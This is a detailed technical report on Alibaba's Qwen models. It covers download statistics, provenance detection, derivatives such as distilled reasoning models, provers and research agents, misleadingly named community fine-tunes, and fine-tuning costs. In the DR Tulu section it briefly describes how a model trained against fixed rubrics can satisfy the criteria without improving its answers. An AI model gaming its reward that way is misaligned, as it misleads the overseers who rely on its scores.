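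Lambert and Brand attribute Qwen's overall lead to these small models, but the six account for only part of it. Qwen had 153.6 million downloads that February, against 71.2 million for the next eight developers combined. Without the six models, it would still have had 120.7 million. Much of that probably came from other small models, such as the Qwen2.5 models in the table.

It is much less clear how many people these downloads represent. Hugging Face records a download whenever anything requests a model's files, and many of those requests come from automated tests. When developers change AI software, a server often fetches a model to check that the software still runs, and developers choose a small model because it is quick to fetch. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3-0.6B is about 1.2 gigabytes, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is nearly 800. Lambert and Brand add that a small model can stand in for every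 model with the same architecture, so a test of whether a program supports Qwen3 may well use the smallest Qwen3. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose tests download OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model that hardly anyone uses.

Download counts can also understate the use of large models, because a company can download a model once, store it and serve it to thousands of customers.

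Comparing Qwen with DeepSeek gives some idea of how much the counting method matters. On the raw counts, Qwen had 325.4 million downloads by September 2025. DeepSeek had 128.2 million by the following January, so it must have had less than half as many as Qwen in September. But when Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and included only models from the past year, DeepSeek's account had 9.6 per cent of downloads and Qwen's had 4.6 per cent. Repeated automatic requests for small Qwen models would produce such a reversal. However, automation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two studies cover different models and periods, and DeepSeek's R1 was very popular in early 2025.

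People still prefer small models after some of these corrections. Longpre and colleagues found that the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, although their data include the small models that search engines and image classifiers use. There are also far more small models, which increases their combined downloads. Hugging Face compared only the most popular models in each size range and reported that those with one to nine billion parameters get about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion. All of these figures are for downloads, and the sizes people download most may not be the ones they fine-tune most.

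### Finding undeclared parents

Where an uploader has not named the parent, it is sometimes possible to work it out from the model itself.

One approach is to give two models the same unfinished sentences and compare the next word each would choose. Fine-tuning changes only some of these choices, so a derivative should agree with its parent more often than an unrelated model does. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) re-ran a test of this kind, by Nikolic and colleagues, on 160 pairs of related models and 2,400 pairs of unrelated ones. The test found 146 of the related pairs (a recall of 91.25 per cent) and made one false match (a precision of 99.32 per cent).

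One false match in 2,400 is impressive for a check on one suspected copy, but less so for a search of all of Hugging Face. At that rate, comparing a million unlabelled language models with 50 possible Qwen parents would produce about 21,000 false matches, though the rate comes from a single error, so the true number could be very different. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* that, in practice, earlier tests became less accurate as the number of candidate parents grew, especially when none of the candidates was the real one.

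Qiu and colleagues judge all the candidates together. They measure how closely each one matches the model in question and test whether the best match is closer than chance would explain. If it is, they set that candidate aside as a probable ancestor and repeat the test on the rest, stopping when no candidate passes. They tried this on 455 models of up to three billion parameters. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96 per cent of cases and identified 2.1 models on average, so it rarely added a wrong one.

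Similar outputs don't show which of two models came first. To work that out, Li and colleagues compare the models' weights with those of a third model from the same family. Suppose two people separately fine-tune Qwen3-4B, one on tax law and one on Portuguese. Their training changes the weights in different directions, so the angle between the two fine-tunes, measured from Qwen3-4B, is nearly 90 degrees. Measured from the tax model, the angle between Qwen3-4B and the Portuguese model is smaller, because reaching either one involves undoing the tax training. If both fine-tunes changed the weights by the same amount, that angle is about 45 degrees. The model with the wider angle is therefore probably the parent.

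This rule picked the right parent in 95.3 per cent of decisions in a test on 176 models from 16 families. The method requires the full weights and a set of models already known to be related. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the descriptions on Hugging Face, so any mistakes by uploaders affect the score.

Neither group tried to recount Qwen's derivatives. A partial check could test a random thousand of the roughly 87,000 models that have a Qwen tag but no recognised Qwen parent. The proportion containing Qwen's weights would show roughly how far the derivative count is too low.

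## What developers have built on Qwen

Developers have tended to build the best-documented Qwen derivatives by distillation, in which a model is trained on examples generated by a much larger one. They removed the bad examples before training. Most of these projects started with Qwen's weights and used examples from another company's model. The resulting models include some that solve competition mathematics problems, search the medical literature and write proofs that a computer can check.

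These cases show what developers can build on Qwen, but they are a poor guide to typical results. Developers rarely write papers about fine-tunes that turned out worse than the original, so the ones with papers are mostly successes. Qwen2.5-7B alone has 1,030 fine-tunes, according to the page for ByteDance Seed's *BFS-Prover-V2*, a theorem prover that started from that model.

### DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models

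In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, so DeepSeek also distilled it into six smaller models, four based on Qwen2.5 and two on Llama. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the process in enough detail to follow each step.

DeepSeek began with a large set of problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers it could check. A partly trained version of R1 attempted each one several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct attempts. It checked many of the answers with fixed rules and used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare others with a reference answer. It also removed attempts whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. Roughly 200,000 more covered writing, translation and factual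 questions, and some of those came from V3's training data. All 800,000 came from the unfinished R1 and from V3, although the paper describes them simply as R1's output.

Mathematics and programming make up three-quarters of the examples but about 92 per cent of the text, because their answers are long. The average mathematics example has 6,094 tokens (the short fragments that a model reads and writes), and the whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens.

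DeepSeek then fine-tuned each parent to predict this text, token by token. It went through the data two or three times, in batches of 64 examples. It made larger adjustments to the small parents than to the big ones, and shrank the adjustments to a tenth of their initial size as training went on. It did not follow this with the reinforcement learning it had used on R1.

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt, averaged over several attempts. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

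| Model | Qwen parent | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 distilled, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 distilled, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
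| GPT-4o (May 2024) | none | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 7B model has about 1 per cent of R1's parameters and solved 70 per cent as many AIME mathematics problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high on AIME as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main products. DeepSeek called this remarkable for a model of that size, but it was well behind GPT-4o in science and programming.

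It is harder to say how much of this came from the distillation, because Alibaba had already trained the two smallest parents heavily on mathematics, and DeepSeek's table of results leaves out the parents' scores before fine-tuning. The best evidence is a separate comparison at 32 billion parameters, where a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone reached 47.0 on AIME and the distilled one reached 72.6. The teacher's examples therefore probably account for most of the improvement, at least at that size.

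DeepSeek released the 7B model under the MIT licence, and the Qwen model it was built on has an Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let people modify the models and sell the results if they keep the legal notices. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B*, a page for a ready-to-run package of the model, lists both licences after three sets of NVIDIA's own terms.

DeepSeek published the weights but not the 800,000 examples, so other developers could use the models but not repeat the training. Hugging Face tried to fill that gap with *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, a model fine-tuned on 350,000 checked answers that it collected from R1. Both the data and the model are public, the model under Apache 2.0. The model card lists the parent as "a variant" of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hugging Face had first changed how the parent encodes each token's position, so that it could train on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The original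 handles only about 4,000, which is less than the average mathematics answer in DeepSeek's set.

### Provers that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. It rejects any proof that contains a gap, so a developer can let a model make thousands of attempts and keep the valid ones without a mathematician reading them. This suits small models, because each attempt takes little compute and the wrong ones can be discarded.

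A group led by Princeton University released Goedel-Prover-V2-8B in July 2025. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built it from Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on proofs that two of DeepSeek's provers had written. They then added examples in which the model reads Lean's error messages and repairs a failed proof. They also needed new problems of the right difficulty. They took some from the unfinished parts of failed proofs, which are often easier problems in their own right. For others, they had Qwen3-32B write simpler versions of problems that the prover couldn't solve and harder versions of those it could. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 46,000 inputs.

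At several points, Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of the trained model with those of the model it had started from:

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the trained ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The developers averaged the weights because long training made the prover's attempts too similar. The prover became more likely to succeed on the first try but less likely to succeed at least once in 32 tries. Averaging restored some of the variety. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B is therefore both a fine-tune of Qwen3-8B and, in a sense, a merge with it.

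The standard test, MiniF2F, has 244 high-school competition problems, and a problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 attempts passes. Lin and colleagues report 84.6 per cent, slightly above the 82.4 per cent of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover. Two rounds of correction raised their model's score to 86.7 per cent. Their own model card, Goedel-LM's *Goedel-Prover-V2-8B*, gives 83.0 per cent without correction, and a later paper on a rival prover lists 79.4 per cent, which its researchers had not measured under their own protocol. The highest and lowest scores without correction are about 12 problems apart. Different versions of Lean or of the test could explain the gap, but when scores for the same model vary this much, a lead of two or three points between provers is weak evidence that one is better. The model has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Featherless' *Goedel-Prover-V2-8B*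 (2025).

That later paper, *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained two newer Qwen models, Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, to work as agents. Within one attempt, an agent can edit a proof file, look up results in Lean's library, run the checker and try again, for up to 30 rounds. The first part of the training used a 33.7-billion-token collection of text about how to break a proof into smaller steps, search for the next step and repair mistakes. The second part used about 36,000 successful proof sessions by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

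Unlike most papers of this kind, theirs includes a control. They also trained each parent on the proof sessions alone, so it is possible to see what the other 33.7 billion tokens added. These are the percentages solved in eight attempts, on MiniF2F and on 672 much harder problems from the Putnam university competition:

| Model | Training | MiniF2F | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Sessions only | 92.6 | 22.3 |
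| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Both parts | 93.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Sessions only | 93.0 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Both parts | 94.3 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (the teacher) | None added | 95.9 | 39.7 |

The extra text helped the 9B model solve about three more MiniF2F problems and 17 more Putnam problems. That is a modest gain for 33.7 billion tokens, nearly eight times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. The older Qwen3-8B gained more, an average of 13.7 points over three tests, but it was tested with one attempt per problem, which leaves more room to improve. The student models nearly match their teacher on the easy problems but are far behind on the hard ones.

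daVinci scored 93.9 per cent and Goedel-Prover 84.6, with daVinci using a quarter as many attempts. But one daVinci attempt can include 30 rounds of checking and revision, while one Goedel attempt is a single proof, so much of the improvement may come from the tools and the extra rounds.

ByteDance's prover instead suggests one step of a proof at a time, and a search program decides which steps to pursue. Both it and Goedel-Prover have an Apache 2.0 licence. Neither has many users by Hugging Face's standards, as their pages showed 899 and 7,140 downloads in a month.

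### A research agent from Ai2

DR Tulu-8B answers questions that require reading, such as which treatments might suit a patient with a particular genetic variant. It searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and other institutions trained it from Qwen3-8B.

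Shao and colleagues started in the usual way, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 example sessions, including the searches, written by OpenAI's GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training algorithm reinforces the better ones. That requires a way to score long answers, and essays have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs.

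They solved this with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Another language model rates how well an answer meets each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The overall score is the weighted sum of these ratings divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 2 for citing the main clinical trial, 1 for covering side effects and −1 for copying text word for word. An answer that cites the trial, half covers the side effects and copies nothing scores (2 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. If the answer also copies text, its score drops to 0.5.

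A model trained against a fixed rubric can learn to satisfy the criteria without writing better answers. So throughout training, Shao and colleagues had a language model read new batches of answers, along with what the searches had found, and write new criteria for the strengths and faults it identified. They dropped any criterion on which all the answers scored the same, since it could not be used to separate good answers from bad ones.

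The four benchmarks in this table cover scientific literature (SQAv2 and ResearchQA), health (HealthBench) and general research questions (DeepResearchBench):

| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, simple search | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After fine-tuning on GPT-5's sessions | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
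| After reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

The average more than doubled, from 31.9 to 65.6, but 31.9 understates Qwen3-8B's ability before the further training. At that stage, the model did better on three of the four tests with a simple search than with the full set of tools. Part of the gain therefore came from learning to use the tools, and 36.5 is a fairer starting point.

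DR Tulu has a higher average than OpenAI's product only because of its score on SQAv2, which weights citations heavily. It is slightly behind on the other three tests, and some of OpenAI's scores come from samples of only 100 questions. The two are roughly level, which is still impressive for an 8B model that costs about $0.002 per query, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's. All four tests use rubrics, so they measure much the same things that the training rewarded, although people wrote or checked the rubrics for the tests.

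Fine-tuning on GPT-5's sessions took 136 GPU hours and added 22 points. Reinforcement learning then took about 27,000 GPU hours, or 70 days on 16 processors, and added just under 12. A developer with a small budget could stop after fine-tuning and keep nearly two-thirds of the gain.

Other agents built on Qwen3-8B include NVIDIA's Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, which decides which tool or larger model should handle each part of a task, and OpenThinker-Agent, an open project for tasks in a computer terminal.

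### Joining a vision encoder to Qwen

NVIDIA built Eagle2.5-8B by joining Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accepts only text, to SigLIP2, an image model from Google. As a result, Eagle2.5-8B accepts images and video as well as text. Wei and colleagues give the SigLIP2 version as siglip2-so400m-patch16-512.

Suppose a user photographs an invoice and asks for the total. SigLIP2 takes an image of 512 by 512 pixels and cuts it into squares of 16 by 16, as the numbers at the end of its name indicate. This makes 1,024 squares, in 32 rows of 32. SigLIP2 turns each square into a list of 1,152 numbers. Google trained it to match pictures with their captions, so these numbers reflect what is in the picture, such as a printed digit or a logo, as well as its colours.

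Qwen also starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, but its lists have 3,584 entries and encode information differently. A model like Eagle therefore needs a connector, a small network that converts SigLIP2's lists into ones that Qwen can use. The simplest connector is a single 1,152 × 3,584 matrix, which has about 4.1 million weights, compared with 7.6 billion in Qwen. The software places the converted lists in the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question, and Qwen processes the whole sequence as if it were text.

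A new connector starts with random weights, so at first its output is useless as input to Qwen. Developers usually train only the connector first, on pictures with captions. Then they train more of the system, often all of it, on questions about images. Many also combine the lists for each block of four neighbouring squares into one, which reduces 1,024 lists to 256. This matters most for video, where a hundred frames would otherwise take up more than 100,000 positions in the sequence.

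Wei and colleagues classify Eagle, which combines SigLIP2 and Qwen, as a merge, probably because it has two declared parents. But the weights of SigLIP2 and Qwen cannot be averaged, since they have different shapes and no matching positions. Some of the merges in the researchers' count must therefore be combinations like Eagle, which keep both parents side by side.

Alibaba also publishes Qwen models with a vision encoder already attached, so developers don't have to add one. Ai2 fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct to make olmOCR, which converts scanned pages into clean text. Microsoft started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make Fara-7B, which operates websites by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. NVIDIA used Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct for Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which reasons about physical scenes for robots. AI Singapore built a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages,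 on the text-only Qwen3-32B.

### Community builds and their names

On 15 August 2026 a developer called Empero published a model named Qwen3.8-9B, although Alibaba had made no such model. According to Qwen's own release list, the Qwen3.8 generation then had two models, one with 2.4 trillion parameters, published on 12 August, and one with 27 billion, published on 14 August. Someone who saw Empero's model that week could easily have mistaken it for Alibaba's newest and smallest Qwen3.8 model.

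According to its model card, Empero's Qwen3.8-9B is derived from Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba released in March. Empero fine-tuned all of the model's weights on about 70,000 answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, generated by the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. It published the result under Apache 2.0.

One user reported the name as "fraudulent and very misleading" and asked Empero to remove the model, arguing that it could damage Alibaba's reputation. Another comment suggested renaming it and adding a warning. The page is now titled Empero's *Qwen3.8-9B-Distill*, which is better but could still suggest that Alibaba distilled it. Meanwhile, another account had converted the model for a different program under the title *Qwen3.8 Distilled 9B Now With Vision*. It copied the old card, including the "Qwen3.8-9B" heading, and renaming Empero's repository does not change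 that copy. The model's vision capability comes from its Qwen3.5 parent, and Empero neither trained nor tested it.

Empero's test results also look better than they are. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, the card shows a rise from 54.6 to 75.1 per cent. Under a stricter method, which accepts only answers in exactly the right format, the parent, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 25.1 per cent. That is about what random guessing would give with four options per question, and too low to reflect what the model knows. The parent was evidently giving many answers in the wrong format, and even the looser method may have missed some. At least part of the 20-point gain probably comes from better formatting.

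On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 88.5 to 87.0. All four GSM8K scores on the card are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that Empero used only 200 questions. If so, the drop is three questions and could easily be chance. The scores are not good evidence that the model got better or worse at mathematics, even though Empero had weighted the training towards it.

An earlier Empero model, Qwythos-9B-Claude-Mythos-5-1M, reached far more people. It is named after Anthropic's Claude Mythos but contains no Anthropic weights. The copy of its card in Interfaze's *Qwythos 9B Claude Mythos 5 1M* lists the parent model as a "deeply uncensored" Qwen3.5-9B, presumably one already altered to refuse fewer requests. Empero trained that model on more than 500 million tokens, which Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) describes as the output of Claude Mythos and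 Claude Fable.

The GGUF version of Qwythos had 2.04 million downloads in 30 days, more than the main repository of any of the 15 notable releases in Hugging Face's review. The most downloaded of those, a document reader from the Chinese company Baidu, had 1.85 million. Some of the Qwythos downloads were surely automatic, but the name of a famous model probably helped. The review repeats a reported gain of 34 points on MMLU over the parent model. A gain that large means the parent scored at most 66 per cent, so the comparison may have the same formatting problem as the one for Qwen3.8-9B.

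Other community models are named after two companies' models. One is *Qwen3.5-9B-DeepSeek-V4-Flash* (Jackrong, 2026), which had 3,271 downloads in a month. A 9B model cannot contain the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, so the second half of the name can only refer to a teacher model or a style. Jackrong warns that the model may reason at length about simple questions and that some of its safety behaviour may have got worse.

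Names become even less informative when people build on these models. *CodeClawd*, whose name includes neither Qwen nor Empero, is a fine-tune of another Empero model, Qwen3.5-9B-Claude-Opus-4.6-Distill. Its developer trained an adapter on recorded sessions of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and merged it into the model's weights. The developer wanted the model to reproduce a complete coding session, but the training texts were at most 4,096 tokens long, and real sessions are often much longer.

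The parent field on the model card is a much better guide to a model's origin than the name, provided the uploader filled it in honestly. If not, the weights can help identify the parent. Besides testing which of two models came first, Li and colleagues tried to find the original model in each of 16 families, and one version of their method was right every time. A similar check could show that a supposed Qwen3.8 model descends from Qwen3.5, as long as the right candidates are compared.

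### Companies that use Qwen privately

A company can also run Qwen unchanged on its own servers, or fine-tune it and keep the result private. Apache 2.0 allows both and does not require the company to tell anyone. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, among other models. Airbnb may have used Qwen without making a derivative.

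Hosting companies are another group whose work with Qwen is partly hidden. NVIDIA's package of the 7B R1 distillation makes the model easier to run without retraining it. Featherless offers Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with eight bits per weight, so it apparently runs a quantized version.

Developers also use Qwen to write training material for other models, as Lin and colleagues did with Qwen3-32B. Counts of derivatives don't include this use.

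## Sizes, licences and the cost of fine-tuning

Goedel-Prover, DR Tulu and ByteDance's prover all started from Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. A university group can afford to train a model of that size, and people can adapt smaller ones on a single graphics card. Alibaba published a model of seven to nine billion parameters in each main generation from the first Qwen to Qwen3.5, usually under a licence that lets developers sell what they make from it.

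### The sizes on offer

Alibaba publishes most sizes as both a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to answer questions and follow requests. A developer with a few thousand examples will usually start from the instruction-tuned model because it can already answer questions. Someone with millions of examples, or a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of a training method, may prefer the base model.

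This table draws mainly on the Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and on Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*. In a name such as 30B-A3B, the second number is how many billion parameters the model uses at each step.

| Generation | Open-weight sizes | Sizes with a base version | Training tokens | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | All | 18 trillion | 29 | Apache 2.0, except 3B and 72B |
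| Qwen3 (April 2025) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | All except 32B and 235B-A22B | 36 trillion | 119 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (February–March 2026) | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B, 397B-A17B | 0.8B to 9B, and 35B-A3B | "Trillions" | 201 | Apache 2.0 |

Alibaba gave no exact token count for Qwen3.5. Researchers praised the company for releasing base versions of the small models, according to VentureBeat.

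The Qwen2.5 report says the team brought back models with 3 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters because they suited people with limited resources and because other open families had few models of those sizes. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 each had eight sizes, but the newest generations have fewer so far. Qwen3.8 has models with 27 billion, 125 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters, and Qwen4 has one open model, with 35 billion. The small Qwen3.5 models therefore appear to be Alibaba's newest below 10 billion parameters.

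Meta and Google, the two main rivals, offered these text models over the first two of those periods:

| Family | Open-weight sizes | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (Google, mid-2024) | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2, 8 and 13 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (Meta, July and September 2024) | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B | Up to 9 trillion for 1B and 3B, about 15 trillion for the rest |
| Gemma 3 (Google, March 2025) | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion |
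| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | 109B and 402B, each using 17B per step | About 40 and 22 trillion |

In 2024 Alibaba, Meta and Google offered models in much the same range of sizes, though Meta had no text model between 8B and 70B. Their ranges diverged in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. Its smaller model has 109 billion parameters, so anyone who wanted a small Llama had to use one from the year before. The Qwen3 report compares Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, which was then nine months old. Google had new small models, so a developer choosing a 4B model to fine-tune that spring mostly had to choose between Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

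Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model, including the small ones, on the full 36 trillion tokens. Google trained the 4B version of Gemma 3 on four trillion, according to its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The difference in what the models learned is smaller than that nine-to-one ratio, because Google trained Gemma to match a larger model's probabilities for up to 256 possible next tokens at each position, which carries more information than the one token that actually came next. The two families also split text into tokens differently, so their token counts aren't directly comparable.

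Qwen's four-billion-parameter models have become more capable without growing in size. Qwen3-4B scored 55.9 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2, according to its model card. Alibaba reported both scores, which are for the mode in which the model reasons before answering. The newer model also accepts images, and its vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens, up from 150,000. Alibaba Cloud estimates that the larger vocabulary makes encoding 10 to 60 per cent more efficient in most languages, so a developer working in Portuguese, for example, may pay for fewer tokens.

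Alibaba recommends fine-tuning for its smallest models. The model cards for *Qwen3.5-0.8B* and *Qwen3.5-2B*, which users copied along with the models, list the intended uses as "prototyping, task-specific fine-tuning, and other research or development purposes".

### How Alibaba trained the small Qwen3 models

Training began with the same three stages for every size. The models were trained first on about 30 trillion tokens of general text, in sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, then on about five trillion tokens with more science, mathematics and code, and finally on a few hundred billion tokens of longer texts. Older Qwen models helped produce this data. Qwen2.5-VL extracted text from PDF documents, and Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding versions generated textbooks, exercises and code. In the team's tests, the base models from 1.7B to 14B roughly matched Qwen2.5 base models about twice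 their size.

After that, the team trained its two largest models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, in four stages that included two rounds of reinforcement learning. It then trained the other six in two phases, using the two largest as teachers.

In the first phase, the teachers wrote answers and the student learned to reproduce them. DeepSeek made its small R1 models this way. The weakness is that the student trains only on good answers, so its training never covers how to continue after a mistake in its own answer.

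The second phase addresses this. The student writes the answer itself, and at each token the teacher calculates its own probabilities for what should come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If s(x) is the student's probability for token x and t(x) is the teacher's, one form of it is

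Σ s(x) log( s(x) / t(x) )

summed over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the next token must be either 7 or 8. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives 0.8 to the 7 and 0.2 to the 8. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22, and it falls to zero when the two agree. The Qwen3 report doesn't specify whether the team used this form or the one with s and t swapped.

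The team compared the second phase with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8B model at the end of the first phase and using only mathematics and programming problems:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
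| Then the second phase | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test at a tenth of the cost. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, distillation costs $3,600 and reinforcement learning about $36,000. A likely reason for the better results is that this kind of reinforcement learning mostly provides feedback on whether a whole answer was right, while distillation provides feedback from the teacher model on every token.

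The comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher models, which needed reinforcement learning themselves. Alibaba could spread that cost over six student models, and outside developers get the teachers for free. But a developer can't use distillation without a better model to distil from.

The team also claims that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve and that reinforcement learning did not. This claim is much weaker because it rests on the share of AIME problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. With distillation, that share rose from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent for the 2024 exam and from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent for 2025. Each exam has 30 problems, so the model solved one more problem per exam.

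The finished small models were strong for their size. Qwen3-4B scored 73.8 on AIME 2024, slightly above the 72.6 of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, which was only three months older. It did worse on tests that depend more on knowledge, such as GPQA Diamond, where it scored 55.9 against 62.1, so small models seem to learn reasoning habits more easily than facts.

Alibaba used the same approach for its next vision models, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The 4B version scored 74.5 on AIME 2025, up from 65.6 for the original Qwen3-4B, even though it was also trained to handle images. An updated text-only Qwen3-4B scored 81.3, so most of that gain probably came from better training in general.

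Developers can copy the recipe. All the Qwen3 models share one vocabulary, so a developer can compare the probabilities that Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B assign to each token. With a teacher from another family, the tokens usually don't line up, which makes the second phase harder.

### The memory needed for a 4B model

For a developer with one graphics card, the first obstacle is usually memory. Running a 4B model at 16 bits per weight takes eight gigabytes. Training all of it takes about eight times as much, because the software has to keep several numbers for every parameter:

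- the weight itself, at 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment (2 bytes)
- a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, since rounding would wipe out very small adjustments at 16 bits (4 bytes)
- two running averages of past gradients, which the usual optimizer, Adam, uses to steady the adjustments (8 bytes)

Full fine-tuning typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 64 gigabytes for a model with four billion parameters. It also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps to compute the gradients. Activations take more memory when the software processes longer texts or more of them at once. All this just about fits on a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes, but not on a gaming card with 24.

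LoRA avoids most of the cost because the developer trains only the thin matrices B and A and leaves W alone. In practice the software also scales their product, so for an input x the model calculates

y = Wx + (α/r)BAx

where r is the rank (the number of columns in B and rows in A) and α is a constant that sets how strongly the adapter acts. B starts out as all zeros, so before training the model behaves exactly like its parent.

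Qwen3.5-4B represents each token as a list of 2,560 numbers. A matrix that turns one such list into another has 2,560 × 2,560 = 6,553,600 weights. At rank 16, B and A together have 16 × (2,560 + 2,560) = 81,920 weights, or 1.25 per cent as many. Only the weights in B and A need gradients and running averages.

The saving is similar across the whole model. Most of the weights in Qwen3.5-4B are in its 32 feed-forward layers. Each layer has three matrices of 2,560 by 9,216, for a total of about 2.3 billion weights. Rank-16 adapters for all of these matrices have 18 million weights, which take up only 0.3 gigabytes even at 16 bytes each.

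The frozen weights still have to be in memory, but training doesn't change them, so the developer can also store them at four bits each. This combination is called QLoRA. The software converts each matrix back to higher precision when a calculation uses it.

| Method | Model weights | Everything else except activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8 GB | 56 GB | 64 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 8 GB | 0.3 GB | about 8.3 GB |
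| QLoRA, 4-bit weights | 2 GB | 0.3 GB | about 2.3 GB |

With short texts, the last of these fits on an ordinary gaming laptop. The result may not be as good as full fine-tuning, because a rank-16 adapter can only change each matrix in a limited way and the four-bit weights are slightly inaccurate from the start. But this matters little to a hobbyist whose only alternative to QLoRA is no training at all.

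The same calculations can be used to check published figures. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* gives 24 gigabytes for QLoRA on the 27B model, which is plausible, since the four-bit weights take 13.5. It gives "more than 36" for LoRA, but the 16-bit weights alone need 54, so a 40-gigabyte card would be too small. The guide also says full fine-tuning takes four times more memory, without naming the baseline. Four times its QLoRA or LoRA figure would be 96 or 144 gigabytes. The standard calculation gives 432, and getting close to either figure would require a lot of compression or moving data to the computer's main memory.

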